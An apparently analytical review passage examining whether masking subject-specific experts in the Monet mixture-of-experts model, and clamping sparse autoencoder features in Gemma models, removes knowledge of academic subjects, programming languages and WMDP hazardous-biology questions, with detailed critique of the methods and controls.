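The two penalties are compatible with monosemantic experts, even though an expert for cartilage should be active much less often than an expert for dates. The uniformity penalty applies to halves, and each half belongs to 512 experts, so a half can be in regular use while most of those experts are rarely active.

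Neither penalty involves biology, law or any other subject, so any division of Monet's experts by subject emerged from training. Park and colleagues varied the strength of the penalties and found little effect on benchmark scores. The average was 50.5% with no penalties, 51.0% at the strength they chose and 50.2% at five times that strength. Across the same three settings, average ambiguity fell from 0.61 to 0.50 to 0.26. They don't report whether subjects could be removed more cleanly from the models with less ambiguous routing, which would have directly tested the idea behind the design.

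The design reduces performance only slightly. After training on 100 billion tokens of mostly educational web text, the vertical 1.4-billion-parameter model averaged 47.8% on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4% for a LLaMA-style model of similar size trained on the same text.

### Choosing and masking the experts for a subject

Park and colleagues took their 14 subject areas from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and sorted MMLU's 57 subjects into them. They assigned an expert to an area if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in the next-highest area. They counted the remaining experts as generalists.

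This rule uses the ratio of an expert's average weights on different subjects, regardless of how large those weights are. An expert with an average weight of 0.0004 on biology and 0.0001 on health would count as a biology expert. One with 0.02 on biology and 0.015 on health would count as a generalist, although it is fifty times as active on biology. The rule therefore spares most of the experts that two subjects share, which limits damage to other subjects but also limits how much of the target subject can be removed.

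The 1.4-billion-parameter model has 24 layers and reuses each routing decision across four layers, so there are six groups of 262,144 experts to label, or about 1.57 million in total. Just under a third received a subject label. Removing a subject masked an average of about 2% of all experts by setting their weights to zero.

Masking an expert deletes none of its parameters, because other experts can still use both of its halves. Suppose the router gives 0.6 to left half 7, and 0.5 each to right halves 30 and 41. Masking expert (7, 30) removes a weight of 0.3, but expert (7, 41) keeps its weight of 0.3. In the vertical version, the term Aᵢ σ(Uᵢx) depends only on the left half, so it is identical in both experts and keeps half of its original weight. Masking an expert can therefore leave much of what it did in place.

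Park and colleagues do not state which text they used to calculate the routing probabilities. Their account of the labelling follows directly from the division of MMLU into areas, which suggests that they measured routing on the MMLU questions. If so, they chose the experts using the same questions they later used to measure the damage. Gabe M's version of the grid would have prevented this by reserving the test questions for evaluation.

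Because there are so many experts, the choice of text matters. The engineering area has only 145 questions but 24,183 experts, or about 167 per question. Some of these experts may just respond to a word that happens to occur in an engineering question. An appendix shows two experts listed under biology. One responds mostly to words such as "plants", "animals" and "tree". The other responds to "species" and "extinctions", but also to the letters "tort" in "tortoiseshell", "tortured" and "tortilla", so it is probably partly a detector for a word fragment that is common in text about tortoises.

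### How much each subject lost

Removing a subject's experts lowered accuracy on that subject by an average of 2.7 percentage points and on the other 13 subjects by an average of about 0.2 points. The table shows the effect of each removal on its own subject, including how much of the accuracy above 25% was lost.

| Area | Before (%) | After (%) | Share of headroom lost | Experts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
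| Biology | 40.5 | 35.8 | 30% | 39,551 |
| Business | 47.5 | 42.9 | 20% | 24,234 |
| Chemistry | 29.6 | 24.1 | Over 100% | 30,155 |
| Computer science | 28.3 | 27.3 | 32% | 28,766 |
| Economics | 31.3 | 28.9 | 37% | 27,001 |
| Engineering | 33.8 | 29.7 | 47% | 24,183 |
| Health | 38.5 | 35.3 | 24% | 62,398 |
| History | 39.3 | 37.2 | 15% | 118,407 |
| Law | 32.1 | 31.3 | 11% | 47,179 |
| Mathematics | 25.3 | 22.2 | Almost none to lose | 17,787 |
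| Other | 37.2 | 36.9 | 3% | 11,045 |
| Philosophy | 37.9 | 36.4 | 12% | 26,863 |
| Physics | 31.3 | 30.1 | 19% | 22,594 |
| Psychology | 39.9 | 37.3 | 17% | 17,694 |

Monet started with little knowledge of these subjects. Its average headroom was only 10 points, and the removals took away about a quarter of it. The share is about a fifth if chemistry and mathematics, whose scores ended below chance, are left out. Biology is the clearest case, since it had plenty of headroom and lost 30% of it. Without its biology experts, Monet still scored well above chance in biology, so these experts hold at most a minority of its knowledge of the subject. RMU, which retrains the weights, removed 86% of Zephyr-7B's headroom in physics.

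Monet scored no better than chance in mathematics before the removal, so its fall of 3.1 points is unlikely to be a loss of mathematical knowledge. The fall may be noise, or the removal may have changed which answer letters the model tends to choose. The chemistry score has the same problem, since it fell by 5.5 points from a starting point only 4.6 points above chance.

Removing engineering lowered its score by only six questions out of 145, though this was 47% of its headroom. The other 13 removals, which give a rough idea of the noise, each lowered the engineering score by zero to three questions, or 1.6 on average. Six is more than that, but not by enough to rely much on the 47% figure. For computer science, removing the matching experts lowered the score by 1.1 points, but removing experts for other subjects raised it by as much as 1.7.

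Individual cells are therefore unreliable, but the whole grid is much stronger evidence that Monet's removals are selective, even though most of them are weak. In 13 of the 14 areas, removing the area's own experts lowered its score more than any other removal did. The only exception is "Other", a mixed category that lost slightly more when the economics experts were removed. If the labels had nothing to do with the subjects, we would expect an area's own experts to matter most in about one area. Scores fell by more than 2 points in 9 of the 14 cells where the removed subject matched the test, but in only 3 of the 182 cells where it did not.

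If Park and colleagues measured routing on the test questions, we can't tell from the grid how far this selectivity extends beyond those questions. Masking experts that are active on the biology questions should hurt those questions most, even if some of the experts respond only to the questions' wording. Repeating the test on new questions, or using textbook passages to label the experts, would show whether the removal affects biology in general.

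The results for neighbouring subjects show where they share experts. Removing chemistry lowered the biology score by 2.4 points, the largest collateral loss in the grid, and removing biology lowered the health score by 1.9 points. But removing health raised the biology score by 0.7 points. The labelling rule may explain this, because it leaves an expert in place if biology and health use it about equally, so the health mask may omit some experts the model uses for health.

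### More experts did not mean more damage

Removing history masked by far the most experts, 7.5% of the total, but lowered the history score by only 2.1 points. Removing business masked a fifth as many experts but lowered the business score by more than twice as much. Across the 14 areas, the correlation between the number of experts masked and the fall in accuracy is almost exactly zero.

The number of experts may depend on the text of the questions. MMLU's history questions often include a long passage from a historical source, with names and vocabulary that appear nowhere else in the test. Such passages would make many experts look specific to history even if the model doesn't need them to choose the answer. An expert's importance also depends on how much weight it receives, which the labelling rule doesn't account for.

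Removing history took out three times as many experts as removing biology, but it lowered the biology score by only 0.5 points, compared with 4.7 points when biology itself was removed. So the 4.7-point drop can't be explained by the number of experts removed alone.

This comparison does not replace a random control, because the labelling rule selects history experts partly for their low activity on biology text, so removing them should do little harm to biology. Park and colleagues do not report removing an equal number of randomly chosen experts. The most informative control would remove an unlabelled expert for each masked biology expert, choosing one that receives about the same weight on biology questions. If this damaged biology just as much, the labelled experts would matter only because the model uses them on biology, not because they specialise in it. The control would probably also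 damage other subjects more than removing the labelled experts does, and the size of that difference would show how useful the labels are.

### Gemma 2 and the cost of inserting sparse autoencoders

Park and colleagues ran the same 14 removals on three other models. The first was Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters. They removed each subject by suppressing the features specific to it in Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. They used dictionaries with about 262,000 features to match Monet's expert count.

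According to the paper's figures, these removals lowered scores by an average of 4.2 points on the target subject and 4.0 on the other subjects. The method seems to damage all subjects about equally. But these drops are measured against Gemma 2 without an autoencoder, so they include reconstruction error, the damage that the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the activations does even with no features suppressed.

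The full results include Gemma 2 with the autoencoders in place and nothing suppressed, so the effect of inserting them can be separated from the effect of suppressing features. Inserting the autoencoders lowered the biology score from 53.8% to 49.1%. Suppressing the biology features then changed it only slightly, to 49.3%. The next table gives the same calculation for every subject.

| Area | Gemma 2 alone (%) | With autoencoders (%) | Subject's features suppressed (%) | Effect of suppression (points) |
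|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 53.83 | 49.14 | 49.33 | +0.19 |
| Business | 63.91 | 55.57 | 54.35 | −1.22 |
| Chemistry | 32.29 | 31.80 | 32.30 | +0.50 |
| Computer science | 36.78 | 36.34 | 35.89 | −0.45 |
| Economics | 39.34 | 36.46 | 35.79 | −0.67 |
| Engineering | 33.79 | 31.03 | 31.03 | 0.00 |
| Health | 45.90 | 40.38 | 40.03 | −0.35 |
| History | 47.38 | 40.58 | 40.56 | −0.02 |
| Law | 37.48 | 33.79 | 33.97 | +0.18 |
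| Mathematics | 36.62 | 33.74 | 32.02 | −1.72 |
| Other | 43.99 | 40.60 | 40.70 | +0.10 |
| Philosophy | 44.89 | 40.41 | 40.19 | −0.22 |
| Physics | 38.13 | 35.78 | 35.35 | −0.43 |
| Psychology | 52.81 | 46.75 | 47.11 | +0.36 |

Suppression lowered the score on the target subject by an average of 0.3 points. Inserting the autoencoders lowered it by another 3.9 points, over 90% of the total loss. Park and colleagues attribute the broad loss to incomplete reconstruction, but their grid for Gemma 2 still presents it as the effect of removing subjects.

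The accuracy lost to reconstruction is a fair argument for building separable parts into a model from the start. The loss can also be much larger. With a different set of Gemma Scope autoencoders, which rebuild the main stream of activations passed from layer to layer and have 65,000 features each, Gemma 2's MMLU score fell from 43.2% to 25.4%, roughly chance.

But reconstruction error has no bearing on whether the features are monosemantic. The more relevant result is that suppressing them barely changed performance on any subject. This may be because Park and colleagues chose the wrong features or too few of them, or because other parts of the model supplied the same information. Setting a feature to zero may also be too weak an intervention, and experiments on hazardous biology have clamped features to negative values instead.

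There is a simple way to avoid reconstruction error in a test like this. Instead of passing on the autoencoder's copy of the activations, the researcher can keep the original x and subtract only the contributions of the chosen features:

new x = x − f₁d₁ − f₂d₂ − …

With no features chosen, the model runs exactly as before. Any damage then comes from the removal itself.

### OLMoE and the LLaMA-style model

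OLMoE is an ordinary mixture-of-experts model with 6.9 billion parameters, and it uses 1.3 billion of them for each token. None of its experts met the labelling rule for any subject, because their routing was spread too evenly. For each subject, Park and colleagues instead removed the expert that was most often the most active.

The third comparison was the LLaMA-style model with 1.3 billion parameters, which has no experts, so the researchers suppressed individual neurons instead. They chose these neurons by what they call first-layer activations, which could mean activations in the first layer of the whole model or in the first of the two steps inside each feed-forward block. The difference matters because a model's first layer does little beyond recognising words. They labelled an average of 6% of neurons as specialised in each subject, compared with 2.2% of Monet's experts.

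The following table compares the four models. For Gemma 2, the baseline is the model with autoencoders. The last column gives the number of subject areas in which performance fell more when that area was removed than when any other area was.

| Model | Average fall in target (points) | Average fall elsewhere (points) | Share of target headroom lost | Areas hurt most by their own removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
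| Monet | 2.7 | 0.2 | 26% | 13 of 14 |
| Gemma 2 with autoencoders | 0.3 | 0.1 | 2% | 2 of 14 |
| OLMoE | 4.9 | 2.2 | 27% | 6 of 14 |
| LLaMA-style | 2.2 | 1.1 | 21% | 3 of 14 |

Monet was the most selective. OLMoE and the LLaMA-style model lost a similar share of their headroom in the target subjects, but their scores in other subjects fell several times as much as Monet's. In the LLaMA-style model, removing history lowered scores in the other subjects by an average of 3.4 points, while removing engineering and mathematics raised the scores for those two subjects.

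OLMoE's computer science expert could be removed surprisingly cleanly, though this isn't visible in the model's average. The computer science score fell from 39.5% to 30.0%, losing about two-thirds of its headroom above chance, while scores on the other subjects fell by an average of only 0.4 points. No Monet removal eliminated as large a share of the headroom in a subject that started well above chance. Removing OLMoE's law expert, by contrast, lowered scores on the other subjects by 5.0 points on average. OLMoE's experts evidently vary a lot in how cleanly they can be removed, even though none of them passed the labelling rule.

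### What a fair comparison would need

The way Park and colleagues chose units probably explains some of Monet's advantage. For Monet, they compared each expert's activity on one subject with its activity on the others, which avoids removing experts that matter for other subjects. For OLMoE, they chose only the most active expert on a subject, which may well be active on every subject. Removing Monet's most active experts for biology would probably have lowered its performance on other subjects too. A fair test would use the same rule for all the models, such as ranking every unit by the ratio of its activity on the target subject to its activity elsewhere.

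The test should also compare the models at several levels of damage. Pochinkov and Schoots found that the first neurons they pruned were the most selective, so comparing a light removal in one model with a heavy removal in another will tend to favour the light one. A better test would plot both losses over the whole course of a removal, as Pochinkov did. In Monet, researchers could do this by lowering the required ratio from 2 towards 1. The curve would also show whether Monet can lose most of its biology with acceptable damage to other subjects, or whether the other 70% of the headroom depends on experts that every subject uses.

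Of the three comparison models, only the LLaMA-style one had the same training data as Monet. OLMoE's scores match those of the version trained on 5 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as Monet, and Gemma 2 was trained on 2 trillion. A model that has learned more can lose more when parts of it are removed, and it may also store what it learned differently. Matched random removals would help account for these differences too.

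### Cleaner experts in ordinary models

Park and colleagues attribute OLMoE's results to polysemanticity, reasoning that a model with few experts has to mix unrelated knowledge in each one. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) found in *The Expert Strikes Back* that the experts in OLMoE and similar models are considerably less polysemantic than this suggests.

They compared mixture-of-experts models with dense models, which use all their neurons on every token. Their twelve models included OLMoE, and they tested 58 concepts covering parts of speech, code, the typesetting language LaTeX and ordinary text. For each concept, they trained a simple classifier to detect it from the activations of k neurons, with k from 1 to 64. If one neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron devoted to that concept, but if the classifier needs dozens, the concept is spread across many neurons.

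Neurons inside experts did better than neurons in dense models, and the gap was largest when the classifier could use only one neuron. OLMoE also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Models that activate a smaller fraction of their experts generally had cleaner neurons. Mixtral, which activates a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3, which activates about 6%. This trend supports the idea behind Monet, since Monet activates a far smaller fraction than either.

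The method may exaggerate the advantage of experts. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert from any layer, but a dense model has only one candidate per layer. They also tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it. Half of the original examples contained the concept, but the share could be very different among the tokens sent to one expert. If 90% of those tokens contained the concept, a classifier that always predicted it would score 0.95 out of 1 on the measure they used. Unless the examples were rebalanced, some of the high scores could reflect how the router sorted the tokens more than what the neurons detect.

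Herbst and colleagues also studied whole experts. They gave a language model 20 passages on which an expert contributed strongly, asked it to describe what the expert does, and had a second language model use the description to distinguish new passages for that expert from passages for other experts. Most descriptions scored above 0.8. They then chose 30 OLMoE experts at random and wrote sentences in which each expert should promote a particular word. For example, an expert on idioms should promote "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert was usually among the eight that contributed most to the word, and the router did not use it on about 80% of the sentences written for other experts.

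The descriptions mostly named narrow tasks, not academic subjects. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX and another completes the names of chemicals. Exceptions include an expert that works mostly on patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "task experts", and they support this with a measure of how far the words each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much greater when they sorted the vocabulary into 5,000 narrow clusters than into 10 broad ones. But dividing clusters into smaller ones can never lower this type of measure, so some of the gap is expected, and the descriptions are probably better evidence.

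If experts specialise in tasks, OLMoE's failure under Park and colleagues' rule does not show that its experts are polysemantic. An expert that closes brackets performs one clear task but is needed for questions in mathematics, physics and engineering. Like the "cause" unit in the toy model, it would fail a test based on subjects despite being monosemantic.

A test that keeps only some experts, instead of removing some, also suggests that subjects are not confined to a few experts in ordinary models. Wang, Bhagia and Min report in *EMO* that performance suffers severely when a standard mixture-of-experts model can use only a subset of its experts for a given domain. The experts that a subject uses most are therefore not sufficient for it, though they may still be necessary.

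Monet's main advantage may then be the small size of its experts, more than their purity. Its experts for US states, chemical compounds and Bayesian statistics are much narrower than academic subjects, but Monet has hundreds of thousands of experts, so a researcher can combine many of them into a rough mask for biology. OLMoE has only 64 experts per layer, so removing one takes out a large piece of the model that may handle many tasks.

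The closest equivalent to a 16-neuron Monet expert is thus a neuron inside one of OLMoE's experts. Herbst and colleagues' results suggest that these neurons are fairly specialized, but their study measured how much each expert contributes to a word's score, which is different from removing the expert and testing what the model can no longer do. One could test whether selective removal needs Monet's architecture by applying Monet's labelling rule to OLMoE's neurons and then masking about 2% of them for each subject.

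## Removing one programming language from CodeMonet

Monet's scores on academic subjects could not fall far. Park and colleagues ran the same kind of test on CodeMonet, whose scores could fall further. CodeMonet shares Monet's design and has 1.4 billion parameters, but it was trained only on code, using 100 billion tokens from a collection covering about 86 programming languages. The team picked the six languages in which it scored best, masked the experts for one language at a time, and had the model write programs in all six. They chose which experts to mask by how unevenly the router used them across languages, as they had for academic subjects.

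### Scoring the programs

The problems come from *MultiPL-E* (Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues, 2022), which automatically translated two sets of Python problems into 18 other languages, so that a model faces nearly the same problems in each. Every problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, often with examples. The model writes the rest of the function, and MultiPL-E's software runs the result against tests.

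Park and colleagues' published examples come from HumanEval, one of the two sets. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote its 164 problems by hand for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, with an average of 7.7 tests per problem. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test for that problem.

The score is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k programs is correct. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generate n programs for each problem, count the number c that are correct, and compute

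pass@k = average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn from the n include no correct one. If one program in four is correct and k is 2, for example, the fraction is 3/6 and the problem counts as half solved.

Park and colleagues generated 200 programs per problem and used k = 100, so one correct program among the 200 gives half credit for that problem. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to 0.8. Chen and colleagues had found that higher temperatures work better when k is large, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a correct program.

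A fall in pass@100 is stronger evidence of lost ability than a fall in pass@1. Chen and colleagues show three problems that their model solved in 90%, 17% and 0.5% of single attempts. If a removal lowered the rate on the first problem from 90% to 17%, pass@1 would fall by 73 points, but pass@100 would barely change because 100 attempts would still almost certainly include a success. Even at a rate of 0.5%, the model would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 39% of the time. A pass@100 score near zero therefore means the model almost never writes a correct program.

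Because pass@100 is so lenient, it can also miss damage to the other languages. Removing Python could make the model much less reliable in Java while barely changing Java's pass@100, and Park and colleagues report no pass@1 scores.

Moderate falls in pass@100 are harder to interpret. CodeMonet's best score was 31.6%, not far above the 27.7% that Chen and colleagues measured for GPT-J, an open model that solved 11.6% of the problems with one attempt. If CodeMonet is similar, much of its score comes from problems it solves only occasionally. A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and halving its success rate cuts that chance to 39%.

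### The grid of languages

The table shows the change in pass@100, in percentage points. Each row is a removal and each column is the language tested.

| Removed | Python score | C++ score | Java score | JavaScript score | Lua score | PHP score | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 | −0.9 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −2.9 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| C++ | −3.5 | −15.2 | −2.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 | −2.1 | −1.8 |
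| Java | −5.3 | −0.4 | −20.4 | −2.6 | −0.7 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.9 | −9.1 | −1.4 | −3.1 | −1.4 |
| Lua | −1.1 | −0.2 | +1.7 | −1.1 | −15.7 | −2.5 | −0.6 |
| PHP | −3.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −26.6 | −1.1 |

Each language's score fell most when that language was the one removed. The smallest of these falls, 9.1 points for JavaScript, was larger than any fall in a language that wasn't the target. One HumanEval problem is worth about 0.6 points, and four of the 30 off-target scores went up, so changes of a point or two may well be noise. Removing Java lowered Python's score by 5.3 points, or about nine problems, which is probably a real effect, but removing Python did not visibly lower Java's score.

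A program has almost no chance of passing its tests by luck, so a model that lost a language entirely would score close to zero on it. The next table therefore shows the share of its starting score that each language lost when it was removed.

| Language | Before (%) | After own removal (%) | Share lost | Experts masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 31.6 | 1.1 | 97% | 57,162 |
| PHP | 28.2 | 1.6 | 94% | 53,336 |
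| Lua | 17.0 | 1.2 | 93% | 48,621 |
| Java | 28.7 | 8.4 | 71% | 81,945 |
| C++ | 27.4 | 12.2 | 55% | 64,619 |
| JavaScript | 30.4 | 21.3 | 30% | 175,082 |

On average, the removed language lost 73% of its score, while Monet's academic subjects lost about a quarter of their headroom. Python, PHP and Lua each fell nearly to zero when each was the language removed. Small collateral losses also look larger when measured as a share of the starting score. Lua started at only 17.0%, so the 2.9 points it lost when the team removed Python were 17% of its score.

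The losses were surprisingly complete, given that the Python mask covered under 4% of all experts and the halves that make up a masked expert remain available to other experts. The masked experts may receive most of the routing weight on Python text. If so, losing that much of the layers' output might have ruined the programs by itself. As with academic subjects, Park and colleagues report no control that masks unlabelled experts of equal routing weight.

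### Why JavaScript survived

Removing JavaScript masked 11% of all experts, about three times as many as removing Python, but did the least damage. The three languages with the fewest masked experts lost over 90% of their scores.

The amount of training data does not explain the differences in the number of masked experts. CodeMonet's training text came from a collection that, according to *StarCoder* (2023), contains 64.7 gigabytes of JavaScript, 86.9 of Java and 2.9 of Lua. Java had more data than JavaScript but fewer than half as many masked experts. Lua had less than a twentieth of JavaScript's data but more than a quarter as many masked experts.

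Similarity between languages better explains the small fall. The languages that nearly disappeared are easy to tell apart: Python marks blocks of code with indentation, PHP puts a dollar sign before every variable name, and Lua closes its blocks with the word "end". JavaScript, Java and C++ have similar braces, semicolons and loops. Experts that handled such loops in all three would be generalists, so removing any one language would leave them in place. A model without its JavaScript experts might also write in a generic style with braces, and some of that code would still run as JavaScript, though a Python function written that way would always fail.

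*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) partly supports this account. It reports that Llama 3.1, an ordinary model, has language-specific neurons for most programming languages, but not for Java or C#, which align closely with other languages. CodeMonet, however, had many Java experts, and removing them reduced its Java score by 71%. The two models may differ in what they share between languages, or the two methods may identify different units as specialised.

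JavaScript's similarity to other languages cannot explain why it had so many experts. If it shared most of its machinery with them, few experts should have met the labelling rule. JavaScript files may be unusually varied. They contain code for buttons, animations and web requests, along with the names of many libraries, and a short function that sorts a list needs none of this. Removing Monet's history experts also had a small effect, even though history had the largest mask. Adding up the routing weight that the 175,082 JavaScript experts receive on the test problems would show whether most of them matter there.

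### What the model wrote without its Python experts

Park and colleagues published the model's answers, before and after the removal, to three of the Python prompts. The first prompt asks for a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are closer than a given threshold. The intact model solved this correctly with a pair of nested loops. Without its Python experts, the model wrote a shell script (a list of commands for the operating system) that started a database, a web server and a Flask application.

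The second prompt asks for the length of a string, which takes one line of Python. The altered model wrote something like a C program that prints the lengths of the two example strings in the prompt. The code wasn't correct C because it left out a semicolon and put a whole word in single quotes, which C uses for single characters.

In the third case, the model should have computed an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of a text. Instead, it added another worked example to the description, got the answer wrong, and began a copyright notice.

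None of these answers looks like a failed attempt at the right Python function. They also retain traces of Python. Flask is a tool for building websites in Python, and the extra example in the third answer begins with `>>>`, Python's interactive prompt. But the model generated 200 programs for every problem, so we can't tell from three selected examples how common each kind of failure was. MultiPL-E's software already separates syntax errors from other failures, so a fuller count would be fairly easy. If most of the failures were valid Python that computed the wrong thing, the removal would have damaged more than the model's choice of language.

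### Lost knowledge or a lost tendency

The model may have lost its knowledge of Python, or it may only have lost the tendency to produce it. Cassano and colleagues point out that their prompts never state the target language. The model has to pick it up from the form of the function's first line, the wording of the description and the layout of the examples. Masking the Python experts might stop the model from recognising that a Python function should come next, while leaving most of what it needs to write one. Several tests could distinguish these possibilities:

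- Give the model the first correct line or two of the function, or block every token that could not continue a valid Python program. If it then solves the problems again, it had lost the tendency to write Python and little else.
- Give it a Python function to translate into Java, and run the Java tests. This requires it to read Python without writing any.
- Ask for the result of short expressions on which languages differ. In Python, dividing −7 by 2 with the integer division operator gives −4, because Python rounds down. Java and C++ round towards zero and give −3.
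- Compare the probability that the model assigns to a correct Python function with the probability it assigns to the same function with one bug.

The intact model has to pass each test first. CodeMonet is small and has only learned to continue code, so it might be unable to translate functions or predict results even with all its experts. Park and colleagues have released the trained model and code that reads its routing probabilities, so anyone with modest computing resources could run these tests.

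The positions of the removed experts are weak evidence for a lost tendency. Summed over all six languages, the masks removed more experts in the last four layers (98,906) than in any other group of four, and the fewest in layers 13 to 16 (66,440). The last layers are the closest to the choice of the next token. Studies of ordinary models have found a similar pattern. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) describes middle layers that represent concepts independently of the language, and *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* locates the neurons exclusive to one language in the top layers. Still, the masks removed many experts in the middle layers too.

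### Why languages separate better than academic subjects

A word such as "def" or a dollar sign before a name often identifies the programming language within a line, so a router can easily send different languages to different experts. Biology and health questions, by contrast, share much of their vocabulary.

The measurements are also clearer. CodeMonet's six languages started with an average headroom of about 27 points, compared with 10 for Monet's 14 subjects. A removal can lower an MMLU score merely by disturbing the choice between the letters A to D, whereas running a program checks whether it works. Chance also affects the results less with 200 attempts at each problem than with a single answer.

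Programming tests also magnify damage to the model, because one wrong token can make a whole program fail, while an MMLU answer is only one letter. A model writing a 60-token solution gets the whole program right 55% of the time if each token is 99% likely to be correct, but only 0.2% of the time if each is 90% likely. Comparing the 73% loss in languages with the 26% loss in academic subjects therefore does not show how much better languages separate. The comparison between the target language and the other five is more reliable, because programs in all six languages are fragile in this way.

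The surface differences between languages make the result clear, but they also make it weaker evidence for separate concepts. Six ordinary code models, each trained on one language, could sit behind a router that recognises the language and picks the model. Switching off the Python model would then reduce the Python score to zero and leave the other five scores unchanged. The grid would be perfect even if every neuron were polysemantic. CodeMonet is built differently, because its experts share their halves, but a clean grid could still come from experts that the router sorts by language and that each do many unrelated things.

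### The expert for strings

The clearest example of a concept in CodeMonet is expert 52,338, in layers 13 to 16, which is active on text strings, the data type that programs use for words and sentences. Its strongest examples include the word "String" in C++ code and patterns for matching letters and digits. Park and colleagues present it as evidence that the model keeps one concept in one place, whatever the programming language. Removing one language would probably leave this expert in place.

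If the router uses this expert about equally in several languages, it too is a generalist and stays in place when Python is removed. A model that stored every programming concept this way would lose little more than Python's spelling and grammar. Removing Python's own experts is therefore a poor test of whether the shared ones are monosemantic.

A better test of expert 52,338 would be to mask it, alone or with any other string experts, and compare HumanEval problems about strings with those about numbers. If the expert holds the concept of a string, the model should get worse at string problems in all six languages but not at number problems. The published examples don't all clearly fit that concept, as one is an ampersand in a line of code about an analogue clock. They also include only the tokens on which the expert is most active, so they don't show what else it does when it is less active.

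### Pochinkov's assessment

Pochinkov commented online that Monet's programming language results looked very strong compared with his own earlier attempt, and that the model seemed substantially more monosemantic. He found the academic subject results somewhat rushed but moderately promising, and warned that it was hard to compare Monet properly with his earlier work.

That warning also applies to the languages. He and Schoots measured how well their models predicted the next token, and the code their models were supposed to retain apparently still contained Python. Park and colleagues ran programs and tested each language separately, which would have made a removal look cleaner in any model. CodeMonet had also learned only code, whereas most of the earlier models had to store much more than code.

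Park and colleagues did not run the programming-language test on any other model, such as a LLaMA-style one trained on the same code, so they could not directly measure what Monet's design contributed. Ordinary code models have some of the same structure. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* scores each neuron by how active it is on a language and how strongly the model's error depends on that activity. It reports neurons specialised for single languages, which ablation confirmed, and universal neurons critical for writing code in general. Some of CodeMonet's clean separation may therefore come from the programming languages themselves.

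## Clamping sparse autoencoder features to remove hazardous biology

When Park and colleagues set features of Gemma 2's sparse autoencoders to zero, scores on the target subjects barely changed. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, had the same problem when they tried to remove hazardous biology from two small Google chat models, gemma-2b-it and gemma-2-2b-it. They then forced features to negative values, which made the models give many more wrong answers. However, this is a different intervention from deleting a feature, and its results are harder to interpret.

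### Choosing the features

The target was WMDP-bio, the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, which cover topics such as bioterrorism, viral vectors and pathogens that could cause pandemics. Gemma-2b-it answered 44.0% of them correctly, only 19 points above chance. Farrell and colleagues therefore kept only the questions that the model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four options. This left 172 questions, on which the model's accuracy starts at 100% and can fall 75 points before reaching chance.

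The filter excludes questions the model answered by luck, but not those it answered with test-taking tricks. The longest option is correct in 42% of WMDP-bio questions, and options like "All of the above" are usually correct. Gemma-2b-it could answer 39 of the 172 questions correctly in all 24 orders from the options alone. If a removal left those 39 answers intact and turned the other 133 into guesses, accuracy would fall to about 42%, not the 25% expected from guessing on every question. Some of the 39 may depend on biology, because an informed reader can sometimes tell which of four statements is true. But a score close to 25% may mean that an intervention has disrupted more than the model's knowledge of biology.

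To choose features, the researchers used two collections of text. The forget set was WMDP's own corpus of papers related to bioweapons, and the retain set was WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles. The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the share of tokens on which each feature fires, separately for the two sets.
2. Discard every feature that fires on more than a set share of retain tokens, such as 1%.
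3. Rank the remaining features by how often they fire on the forget set, and take the top N.
4. While the model runs, set each chosen feature to a fixed negative value −c whenever it fires.

Unlike the rules used for neurons and for Monet, this rule doesn't rank features by a ratio. A feature that fires on 3% of biology tokens and 0.8% of Wikipedia tokens ranks above one that fires on 2% and 0.01%, although the second is far more specific to biology. The rule also doesn't account for how much the model's answers depend on a feature.

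The last step changes the model's activations x to

new x = x − (f + c)d

where f is the feature's normal activation and d is its direction. If f is 4 and c is 20, the activations move by 24 units along d. Only 4 of those units remove something that was there. The other 20 push the model in the opposite direction.

### One feature and one question

Farrell and colleagues first clamped a single feature, number 9,163 in a dictionary of about 16,000 that they had trained on layer 9 of gemma-2b-it. It fires on text about natural selection, mutations, fitness and adaptation. Its highest activation was 10.88 on WMDP-bio and 2.6 on ordinary web text.

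The paper's example question asks why it matters that captive bats carry less antibiotic resistance than bats living near people. The correct option, A, is that human activities exert selective pressure that favours resistant bacteria. The model originally gave A a probability above 0.99. Setting the feature to zero made no noticeable difference, and clamping it to −5 did very little. Between −10 and −15 the model's answer began to shift from A to C, and by about −20 the model gave C a probability above 0.99. Scores on unrelated MMLU questions did not drop until the clamp went below −30.

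The result at zero is evidence against localisation, at least in this one feature.

At −20, the model became certain of a wrong option. This does not look much like forgetting, because a model that had lost the relevant knowledge should spread its probability over several options. The feature also fires mainly on the text of option A, so the clamp distorts that option more than the other three. The model may give A a low probability because its representation of A is distorted, while its knowledge of natural selection is intact. An easy test would be to use questions on which the feature fires mainly on a wrong option. Accuracy on these questions should also fall if the clamp removes knowledge, but should hold up if the clamp only distorts whichever option the feature fires on.

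The clamped model got the bat question wrong in 19 of the 24 possible orders of the answer options, close to the 18 expected from guessing. For other features and questions, the number ranged from 2 to 24.

As a control, the researchers clamped randomly chosen features that also fired on this prompt. Some had no effect on the answer, and others changed it but caused a lot of damage elsewhere. Only the features related to biology changed the answer with few side effects. This is decent evidence that the dictionary contained features specific to biology.

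### Ten features against RMU

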